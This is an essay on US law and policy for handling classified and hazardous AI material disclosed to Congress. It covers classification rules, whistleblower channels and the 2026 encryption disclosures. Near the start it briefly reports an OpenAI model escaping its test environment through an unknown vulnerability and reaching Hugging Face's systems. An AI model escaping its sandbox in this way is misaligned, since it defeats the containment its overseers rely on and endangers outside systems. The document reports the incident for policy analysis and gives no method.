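# Safeguarding hazardous and classified AI material disclosed to the US Congress

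## What kinds of AI material are dangerous or secret, and who may receive them

Congress writes the laws that govern AI companies and oversees the agencies that test and buy their products. Both jobs require information that others hold. Some of the most important facts about an advanced AI system are held by the company that built it, and a few of them are dangerous to share. A whistleblower (an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it) or the company itself may want to warn the government. Either can go to an executive agency, such as the Department of Energy or the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. They can also go to Congress, either to a single Senator or Representative (a Member) or to one of the committees through which Members hold hearings and demand documents. Whether Congress can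 safely receive the material depends first on what the material is and which law applies to it.

An engineer at an AI company might hold an internal test report showing that an unreleased model can break into a common industrial control system without human help. An appendix contains the testers' instructions to the model, the working attack code it wrote, and a description of the software flaw it exploited. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a similar incident, in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper concludes that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw that risk coming and told a government body.

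The engineer's report contains evidence that a danger exists: which model was attacked and when, how often the attack worked, which managers read the result and what they decided. It also contains operational detail that would let a reader reproduce the danger. A committee deciding whether to hold a hearing needs the evidence and can usually do without the attack code, but an agency team trying to fix the flaw needs the code. Evidence and operational detail can't always be separated cleanly, since the name of the flawed product is evidence to a legislator and a hint to a skilled attacker. But most documents can be divided well enough, and the government's secrecy rules are based on that assumption. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where the classified portion is small, to move it into a classified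 addendum whenever practicable.

### Classified information and SCI

Classified information is information the US government has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its release would damage national security. The 2009 order sets the level by the harm an official expects from unauthorised disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Officials must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which applies, and must leave the information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it at all.

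Information can be classified only if it meets four conditions. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must fall under a listed subject, and the list includes technological matters relating to national security, vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. The official must also reasonably expect the information's release to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage.

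Attack code written by a model could easily meet the conditions on subject and damage, but most company material fails the condition on ownership. If the company built the model with its own money and tested it on its own machines, the report is not classified, and officials cannot classify it under this order merely because they judge it dangerous.

Different rules would apply if the engineer's team had run the same test under contract for the NSA, because it would have produced the report for the government. A contractor who believes such a report needs classifying must protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. An authorised holder who thinks a marking is wrong may challenge it, but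 the challenge goes to the agency and then, on appeal, to a panel inside the executive branch.

Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is classified intelligence material that requires additional approval to read. The 2009 White House order lets the Director of National Intelligence issue special directives to protect intelligence sources and methods, and SCI controls serve this purpose. An AI company would handle SCI if, for example, an agency hired it to adapt a model to intercepted messages. A report on how that model misbehaved would probably carry SCI controls wherever it quoted the messages, even if the misbehaviour was ordinary.

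### How the June 2026 order enlarges the classified class

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave a group of officials, including the NSA's director, 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" (benchmarks are standard sets of tests) for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final determination to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model, on terms that include confidentiality and nondisclosure, for up to 30 days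 before they release it to other trusted partners.

Under the ownership condition, when government testers run a secret benchmark on a company's model, the government can classify the score because it produced it. It can also classify the threshold and the parts of a company memo that quote either. The same finding about a model could then appear in both an unclassified report on the company's servers and a classified assessment at the NSA. An employee who has read both would have to separate their contents in every conversation with a committee, which is hard to do from memory.

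The June order covers only cyber capabilities, so a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens falls outside it. It also does not classify tests that a company ran earlier for its own purposes. Agencies may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so outsiders cannot tell how many employees will see a classified score. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the resulting framework, including its thresholds. She wrote that submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that a company's own staff might lose some access during the review. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would receive the details.

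The June order does not mention Congress. A committee that wants a benchmark result has to ask the executive branch for it or hear about it from an insider, who may be bound by the nondisclosure terms.

### Restricted Data

Restricted Data is information on nuclear weapons and materials that US law treats as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the Department of Energy authority over such information across the government, as the department explained in the Federal Register (2018). The government doesn't have to own the information, so a private model's output can qualify, for example if a tester asks an unreleased model for help with a nuclear weapon component and it returns a workable design.

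The Department of Energy's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations add a step that fits awkwardly with the idea of secrecy from birth. When people in the United States generate information privately, outside any government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether it is Restricted Data. Neither may delegate the decision. The department must then announce the determination publicly without revealing any details.

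So the status of the tester's transcript is uncertain until one of two people signs a document, and both may be unaware that the transcript exists. A cautious employee would treat it as Restricted Data from the start, because wrongly assuming that it isn't could be a crime.

### Hazardous unclassified information and trade secrets

Hazardous unclassified information could help someone cause serious harm but has no government secrecy marking. The engineer's attack code is in this category if the company did the work for itself. Other examples are a set of prompts that defeats a public model's safeguards and a transcript in which a model corrects a user's mistakes in growing a pathogen.

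No general secrecy statute covers this material, but Congress has passed laws for particular kinds of it. For example, a section of the U.S. Code covers the confidentiality of nuclear "safeguards information", which concerns the protection of nuclear plants and materials. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the government also put two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, which effectively took them off the market for a time. Export controls restrict transfers abroad and to foreign nationals, but they do not govern how a congressional office in Washington stores a file.

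AI widens this gap because a model can gather scattered public facts into usable instructions. The 2009 order lets an agency classify a compilation of unclassified government information if the combination reveals something that the individual items do not. It gives agencies no such power over a private company's compilation.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court if it is stolen. In AI, the most valuable trade secrets are usually model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards, so the weights of a dangerous model are the clearest example of operational detail. A warning to Congress would probably never need to include them.

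Trade-secret law protects the owner, not the public, so a company may give its own secrets to anyone. The 2016 act makes an exception for employees, who may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This exception is of limited use because much of what worries AI insiders is legal. Sayidali and colleagues cite a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

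### Who may receive each class

Under the 2009 order, a person must have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know before seeing classified information. A clearance is a finding, after a background check, that the person may have such information up to a stated level. A need to know is an official reason to see the particular item. By long practice, Members of Congress see classified information by virtue of their office, without going through clearance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), every Representative must first swear a secrecy oath, but the Senate does not require one of Senators. Congressional staff generally need clearances, and each chamber limits how many a Member's office may have.

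A recipient's right to read a document does not give an insider the right to hand it over. For example, a Senator may be entitled to read a Secret report on an AI contract, but the contractor's employee may still commit an offence by delivering it. The table therefore lists each recipient's eligibility and the lawful route for reaching them. The "intelligence committees" are the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The "Gang of Eight" is the party leaders of both chambers and the top two members of each intelligence committee.

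| Recipient | Classified information, including SCI | Restricted Data | Hazardous unclassified information and trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Member | Through an agency | Through an agency; Energy Department insiders may go to a member of the committee overseeing it | Yes |
| Personal office (staff who work for one Member) | Cleared aides, through an agency; no SCI for House aides | Cleared aides, through an agency | Yes |
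| Ordinary committee | Through an agency; for codes and intercepts, see section 798 below | Through an agency; Energy Department insiders may go to members and cleared staff of the committee overseeing it | Yes |
| Intelligence committee | Through an agency, or from an insider who has first gone to an inspector general | Through an agency | Yes |
| Gang of Eight | When the executive branch notifies it | When the executive branch notifies it | Yes, as individual Members |
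| Executive agency | Yes, cleared officials with a need to know | Yes, cleared officials with a need to know | Yes |
| Inspector general | Yes, by secure procedures | Yes, by secure procedures | Yes |

"Yes" in the last column means no general secrecy law prohibits the disclosure. The employee may still be breaking a contract, and if the material is a trade secret, the 2016 act's exception may not apply.

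The entries on Energy Department insiders come from a whistleblower statute for that department. Under the U.S. Code, the permitted recipients are a member of the committee with primary oversight of the relevant agency, that committee's suitably cleared staff, the department's inspector general and the FBI. The list is generous by the standards of secrecy law, but it does not help an engineer whose company has no tie to the department.

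Section 798 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for knowingly giving an unauthorised person classified information about codes, ciphers or the interception of communications. That could include a weakness that a model found in a cipher, once an agency had classified it. Subsection (c) exempts information furnished "upon lawful demand" to "any regularly constituted committee" of either chamber, or to a joint committee. The committee has to ask first, so an engineer who volunteers the material cannot safely rely on the exemption. Nor does it cover disclosure to a single Member. The exemption applies only to section 798, not to the other laws on disclosing secrets.

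The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 provides the main lawful route for taking classified complaints to Congress. It covers employees of the intelligence agencies and their contractors, so an AI company's staff qualify when they work on an NSA contract. The employee reports in writing to an inspector general, the official who investigates an agency from within. PolicyRisk's copy of the current statute, *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, gives the inspector general 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, starting when the employee confirms an intent to tell Congress. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has 7 days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

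An employee may go directly to the intelligence committees only if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or fails to pass it on accurately. Even then, the employee must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees, and must then get and follow the agency head's directions for doing so in line with appropriate security practices. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the same sequence. In effect, the agency that is the subject of the complaint learns of it before Congress does and chooses how it is delivered. The employee can, however, tell an intelligence committee at any point that a complaint exists and the date it was filed. No court can review how the agency head or the inspector general handles the matter.

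The complaint must also raise an "urgent concern" about the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, and a dangerous AI capability discovered during contract work may or may not qualify. In December 2022 Congress loosened the definition by dropping the requirement that the activity involve classified information, though the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community* still has the older wording and records the change only in its notes. In December 2024 Congress provided that disclosing classified information to an intelligence inspector general is authorised even if the person lacks the right clearance, as long as they follow the security procedures. An engineer who comes across a classified benchmark score can therefore legally take it to at least an intelligence inspector general by following those procedures.

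A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, bars reprisals against contractors' employees for lawful disclosures to an inspector general, an intelligence committee or one of its members. The rules above determine which disclosures are lawful.

### The pending AI whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in 2025 as S. 1792. It would forbid employers to retaliate against AI workers who report violations of federal law, failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. The last category would include poor protection of model weights. The permitted recipients include "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress".

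The bill has no rules on handling material, such as requirements for clearances, storage or secure delivery, and it does not distinguish evidence from operational detail. It protects only a "lawful act", so it would not protect an employee who gave classified contract results to an uncleared aide. That limit excludes few disclosures of hazardous unclassified information. As drafted, the bill seems to protect an engineer who emailed the whole test report, including attack code, to any congressional office. AIWI, a whistleblower organisation, has proposed amendments that would extend protection to public disclosure where other reporting has failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

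S. 1792 has not moved since its referral to the Senate's health and labor committee in May 2025, and the bill tracker PolicySoup links no congressional activity to it on its *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports a letter of endorsement from 22 groups. Sayidali and colleagues noted in August 2026 that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and that a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower terms. S. 1792 will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

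## The case for taking dangerous material to agencies

No general secrecy law stops an engineer from giving an unclassified test report, including attack code, to an agency or a congressional committee, so the choice depends on which would handle it better. People who favour agencies argue that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, so the report should go only to a few people who can act on it. An agency, they say, can check whether the attack works and get the flaw fixed, and its staff have passed background checks and can go to prison for giving away secrets. They argue that members of Congress do most of their work in public and are always looking for material to use against their opponents. In their view, Congress can therefore wait until the agency has dealt with the problem.

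### How much risk each reader adds

Suppose fifty people at an agency hold a secret and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disclosing it within a year. If they act independently, the chance that all fifty keep it is 0.999^50, or about 95%. If twenty equally careful people on a committee also read it, the chance falls to about 93%. If each of those twenty is ten times as likely to disclose it, the chance falls to about 78%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a small committee adds little risk unless its readers are much less careful than the agency's. The argument about the number of readers therefore depends on the arguments about vetting and politics.

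It also matters whether the extra readers could use the material. Nobody can recall attack code once it leaks, and a Senator who reads it can't repair the software. Someone who thinks committees are fairly safe could still object to sending them the code, because even a small risk of a leak is too much if sending it achieves nothing. This argument is strong for operational detail but much weaker for evidence that a danger exists.

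### Testing the claim and fixing the flaw

A committee can question witnesses and demand documents, but it can't rerun an attack. If the engineer's testers had accidentally left a password where the model could find it, the result would be much less alarming than it looked, and the committee probably wouldn't notice. An agency team could find the mistake. If the attack was real, the team could warn the software's maker and tell operators what to switch off.

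The NSA is the obvious recipient for material about cyber attacks and encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses) and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. That is a journalist's judgement, and it covers only the NSA's own field. An engineer with a transcript about growing pathogens would need a different agency and might not know which one.

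Mistakes may also do more damage in Congress. *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, a 1997 study by Snider hosted by the CIA, compared how Congress and the executive branch use intelligence. Snider had written the 1992 provision that requires the head of US intelligence to supply it to Congress "where appropriate", and he interviewed more than 50 lawmakers, aides and officials, nearly all without attribution. He found that executive officials usually treat an intelligence report as one consideration among several, while Congress gives it more credence because it seems free of political bias. One official told him that Congress treats intelligence as plaster of Paris and the executive treats it as clay. Congress could easily treat a preliminary test score from an AI company as settled in the same way.

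### Vetting and punishment

Unlike Members of Congress, agency officials must pass a background check before they read classified information. In 1997, according to Snider, the FBI investigated the congressional aides who worked with intelligence, but the aides did not have to take polygraph tests.

Agency officials and members of Congress also face different penalties for disclosing classified information. An official can lose their clearance and job, and possibly go to prison for several years. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from being questioned outside Congress about their legislative acts, so a prosecutor would be unlikely to convict a Senator for reading classified information aloud on the Senate floor.

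This argument applies most clearly to classified material. The engineer's attack code is unmarked, and an official who passed it to a friend would not break the laws on classified information. Officials who handle secrets every day are probably more careful with unmarked files too, but out of habit, and the threat of prosecution adds less to that care than the argument implies.

### How Congress uses secrets

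Snider described an analyst who briefed a Member with no background in national security. At the end of the briefing, the Member said that the American people needed to know what she had just heard. When the analyst reminded her that the briefing was classified, she replied, "Well, I'm declassifying it." She had no power to do so, and her staff talked her out of disclosing anything.

Snider thought the two branches' working conditions explained this kind of behaviour. Most Members, unlike national security officials, are not used to working in secure surroundings. Members want publicity for themselves and their positions, and they search the information they receive for material they can use in political disputes. At briefings they often ask questions designed to support a view they already hold. They are most tempted to use a secret when it undermines the administration. Officials look for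 useful material too, he wrote, but they normally keep their disputes out of public view.

A Member who wants tighter AI regulation might learn in a closed session that a named model can break into a control system. The Member could make a powerful speech by naming the model and the type of system, but would also be telling attackers which model to use and what kind of system to target.

But Snider's evidence is less damning than the anecdote. The Member's staff stopped her, so nothing leaked. Most of the intelligence officials he interviewed acknowledged that Congress had a good record of protecting classified information. They disliked losing control of it, and some admitted that this made them more guarded on Capitol Hill. Snider also noted that the executive sometimes releases intelligence "officially or unofficially" to win an argument with Congress. The study is nearly thirty years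 old, so it doesn't cover how Members behave now that they can publish a remark from their phones within seconds of leaving a briefing.

The executive has often dealt with its worries by telling Congress less. In 1959 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed four committees on Soviet strategic forces without telling them that most of the information came from U-2 spy planes. They found out the next year, when the Soviet Union shot one down. Dulles apologised, citing security, and Snider reports that most Members were understanding. In 1970 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, tried to keep photographs of a Soviet submarine base in Cuba from the House Armed Services Committee, although leaks attributed to administration officials had already brought the story to the press. The CIA showed the committee the photographs anyway, and the committee's chairman told Kissinger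 that he would accept no interference with the committee's right to see intelligence.

By the 1990s agencies were giving the most sensitive details only to a committee's chairman and senior minority member, and telling the other members that they had done so. Committees other than the two intelligence committees heard facts and conclusions but little about how the agencies had obtained them.

### The encryption disclosure of 2026

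The best recent evidence for taking dangerous material to agencies concerns encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. VandeHei reports that from the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei wrote that "the secret held for months."

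Unnamed sources in a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Anthropic had paused its cryptography research by October and that Google had almost stopped its own in November. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had also paused work on possible breakthroughs in cryptography.

The NSA issued an official warning two days later, on 2 December, telling the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It also published guidance on which older methods to find and remove. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other federal cyber offices issued a joint statement the same day. The three offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting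 some of the cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call to switch.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages around the announcement that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. Rumours were circulating that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. Anthropic had also just announced a separate, theoretical attack on the newer standards, though independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. Bitcoin's price plunged, and an unnamed US official said that people did not need to hoard food.

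According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the Financial Times reported the AI companies' role on 3 December. The companies confirmed it in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

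This is roughly how the agency route is supposed to work. The companies took a dangerous finding to people who could understand it, and those people told operators how to protect themselves. A committee could not have written the NSA's guidance. The public got a warning, though a muddled one, and the attack method stayed secret.

But the companies share the credit with the agencies for keeping the secret. They knew about the findings first, restricted access to them, and tightened security around their most capable models. A company's privately funded discovery does not become classified because the NSA asks for silence, so the secret depended heavily on the companies' cooperation. They had their own reasons to cooperate, since a leak would have endangered their systems along with everyone else's.

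More than three companies and two agencies were told about the discovery. The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer publicly confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, as writing that "we were briefed on something". Prince advised readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of encryption, needed replacing. It is hard to judge how much he revealed, because the NSA had just issued its own list of methods to remove.

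Some of the story got out early. The Information reported the OpenAI pause before the government said anything, and by 7 December two unnamed people had described the NSA's draft rules for the companies to Reuters. Nobody has publicly identified these sources, so it would be unfair to count the disclosures against the agencies, the companies or Congress. The press learned of the problem and the government's response to it, but not the method of attack.

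Even if the agencies deserved full credit, a single success is very weak evidence of how often they keep secrets of this kind. By the usual statistical standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. A real comparison needs many cases on both sides, including the failures.

The argument also depends on what Congress knew, which isn't public. Neither the companies' statement nor VandeHei's account of the private talks mentions Congress. A 1980 law requires the executive to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed of intelligence activities", but a company's report to the NSA may not count as an intelligence activity, and a request to stop research looks more like regulation. If the committees learned of the discoveries in the summer, they kept the secret too, and the episode supports trusting them as much as the agencies. Otherwise,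 it is no evidence of what they would have done.

### Whether encryption is a special case

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's control of this research in a podcast released on 6 December. He said officials were right to claim the decision about "who sees what when". But he called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong. The NSA has made and broken codes for decades. No agency has comparable expertise in, say, models that deceive their testers, so Altman's argument does not extend easily to other AI dangers.

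Even for encryption, keeping the work inside a small circle has drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, argued that foreign companies would do the research themselves: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI made the point more mildly in their joint statement, which said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Secrecy provides extra time only until others make the same discovery, and the two companies' research teams had already made theirs separately.

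The NSA may nevertheless tighten its control over AI work on cryptography. According to Reuters' sources, it is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and separately requiring that it get the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. If they were formal rules, and the NSA then classified the results, an engineer worried about one of them would no longer be free to take it straight to a congressional committee.

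Congress has meanwhile begun to examine the subject in its usual way, through public hearings. A House subcommittee scheduled a hearing on AI and encryption for 10 December, and the notice for the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* listed it as open to the public and press. The four listed witnesses came from two cybersecurity companies, an industry coalition and a research institute, with none from the NSA or the companies that had found the weaknesses.

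## The case for taking dangerous material to committees

People who want dangerous AI material to go to Congress distrust the agencies. An agency that receives a warning may be the company's customer, may informally control which models the company sells, or may have caused the danger itself. In each case its officials have a reason to keep the warning quiet. Proponents argue that a congressional committee has no such stake and, unlike an agency, can compel witnesses to answer, withhold money and start changing the law. Both parties have seats on it, so the President's allies can't suppress a warning without their opponents knowing. Proponents also think committees have kept secrets well enough that the agencies' tighter security isn't worth losing an independent check.

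### Agencies with a stake in the answer

The government now buys AI from the same companies whose models it tests. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while the companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts. An engineer who tells officials that a model the government has just bought is unsafe is also asking them to admit that they made a bad purchase.

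The company worries instead that officials will punish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a legal and political fight between the Department of Defense and Anthropic that began in February 2026, and links it to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate a contract for work on classified systems. A company that watched this may hesitate to send the same government a damaging test result. This fear doesn't always prevent disclosure, since Anthropic still took its encryption findings to the NSA that summer.

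Sometimes the agency itself is at fault. In June, Fox (2026), the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, gave the House intelligence committee several examples in *Statement for the Record*. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate investigation exposed CIA assassination planning and NSA surveillance that swept in Americans' communications. Decades later, Senate staff found that the CIA had misrepresented its interrogation methods to policymakers and Congress. An insider who had reported either matter only to the agency concerned would probably have achieved little. Fox, who was asking Congress for law enforcement powers, instead concluded that a stronger inspector general could have caught the abuses earlier.

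### The secret review of unreleased models

Supporters of the committee route have a current example. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which he didn't name, and that it wasn't clear why it kept this quiet. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of the government's approach overall. Constantin (2026) repeated the account in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* and noted that her outlet had not verified it. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) had reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing programme.

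The events of June are better documented. Five Democratic senators described them in a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The department negotiated privately with Anthropic for eighteen days before lifting the controls.

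On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The June order on frontier models expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, and the legal site Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system that had no statutory basis. But when a company complies with a request, there is no order for a court to strike down. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary licensing regime in practice, as does the Center for American Progress, a think tank well to the foundation's left.

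A secret regulator would need checking even if it were right about every model. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could block one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested. To rule that out, someone outside the executive branch would have to compare the decisions with the test results, some of which are classified, so public documents would not be enough. Congress also can't request information that it doesn't know exists, as Snider noted in 1997. An insider can solve that problem by telling a committee that the NSA rejected a model, and roughly why, without handing over any tests.

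Companies and reporters also provide some check. A company can sue, though one that needs approval for its next model has a strong reason to stay quiet. Reporters revealed the review, but they have no power to subpoena the NSA.

So far Congress has made little visible use of its advantage. The five senators asked for answers within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their nine questions covered the standards for restricting a model, companies' rights of appeal, and the legal basis for any changes that officials had told a developer to make, "formally or informally". The senators also called for a statute. But individual senators can't compel a reply by letter. A committee can do so by subpoena, which normally needs the support of its chairman or a majority of its members. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the administration had still not published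 its framework for reviewing models.

### Complaints that stalled inside the executive

Classified complaints officially reach Congress through the agencies, where they can get stuck. Fox's office received 52 "urgent concern" complaints by this route over five fiscal years. He reviewed how the office had handled them and found "systemic delays and coordination problems". He accused agencies of "delay, deter, deny" tactics. In one case from January 2026, his investigators asked another agency's inspector general about related reviews. That office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although its own review had been running for eight days. Fox had to rule by the fourteenth day and wasn't confident that he had the evidence he needed.

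The best-known delay came in 2019. An intelligence employee complained about a telephone call in which President Trump asked Ukraine's president, as a "favor," to announce that he was investigating Democrats (Klepper, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence held it past the seven-day limit after Justice Department lawyers advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The intelligence committees received it in late September, after the inspector general had told them that it existed. The House impeached Trump over the call, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

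A complaint concerning Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, took much longer. The anonymous complainant alleged that someone had restricted distribution of a highly classified report for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed, also for political reasons, to report a possible crime. Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents the complainant, set out the dates in a letter that quotes Fox's account to Congress. The complainant filed a single page in mid-April 2025 and completed the complaint on 21 May. On 4 June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, concluded that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not determine whether they were credible. The complainant could therefore go to the intelligence committees directly, once Gabbard had given directions for doing so securely.

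The complainant asked for those directions on 6 June. The inspector general's lawyer asked Gabbard's office about them at least monthly, and the complainant's lawyers wrote in November, but no directions came. Gabbard gave final approval for sending the complaint itself on 30 January 2026, nearly eight months after the first request, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*.

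Fox then delivered copies by hand to the Gang of Eight, who had to read and return them without taking notes. Nextgov's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026) reports that the copies were heavily redacted. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, protested in a letter of 24 February, which Senator Warner's office (2026) published. They wrote that the complainant still had no directions and that Gabbard's office had refused to show them the full underlying intelligence report. The office cited executive privilege, which normally protects a president's discussions with close advisers. By then the press had reported that the intelligence concerned Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law. Warner and Himes said the redactions prevented them from confirming that report.

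In the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, Gabbard blamed the complainant for putting highly sensitive intelligence in the complaint instead of referring to it, which she said forced the inspector general to keep the file in a safe. The complainant's lawyers replied that the original page had deliberately left such material out and that investigators had asked for it later. Both sides thus agreed that a complaint without the sensitive detail would have been easier to move.

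The complaint may also have been weak. Johnson decided on 9 June, after seeing new evidence, that the first allegation did not appear credible. *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (Klepper, 2026) reports that the Republican chairmen of both intelligence committees dismissed the complaint within days of its arrival, while Warner called the delay an effort to bury it. But the chairmen could have dismissed a weak complaint the previous summer if they had received it then. The delay was possible because the law sets no deadline for the director's directions, as Gabbard's office pointed out. An AI engineer on an intelligence contract could face the same wait.

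Having both parties present helped only partly, because the Democrats could read the redacted complaint and object in public but couldn't get the underlying report.

### Secrets kept, and warnings left in the safe

The agencies' own staff provided some of the best evidence that committees can keep secrets. Apart from a handful of well-known and "somewhat dated" cases, none of the intelligence officials Snider interviewed could name a Member or aide who had compromised intelligence. None thought leaks were serious enough to justify sharing less with Congress. The officials spoke without attribution, so they had little reason to flatter the committees that controlled their budgets. However, Snider also found that investigators rarely identify leakers in either branch, which weakens this evidence.

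The Ukraine case suggests that a committee can keep politically explosive testimony secret for years, through changes of party control. The House intelligence committee heard the inspector general behind closed doors. According to ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, the transcripts stayed locked in a safe until the committee voted to release them on 24 March 2026, more than six years after the impeachment. Gabbard's office regards this as concealment.

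The Pentagon Papers are an older test. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND research institute, began photocopying this Top Secret, 7,000-page study of the Vietnam War in October 1969. In November, without authorisation, he began giving it to Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright seemed an ideal recipient because he had been holding televised hearings that questioned the war since 1966, according to the Levin Center's *Congress Investigates the Vietnam War* (2024). But Ellsberg writes in *Pentagon Papers* that Fulbright didn't bring out the study at a hearing because he feared reprisals from the executive.

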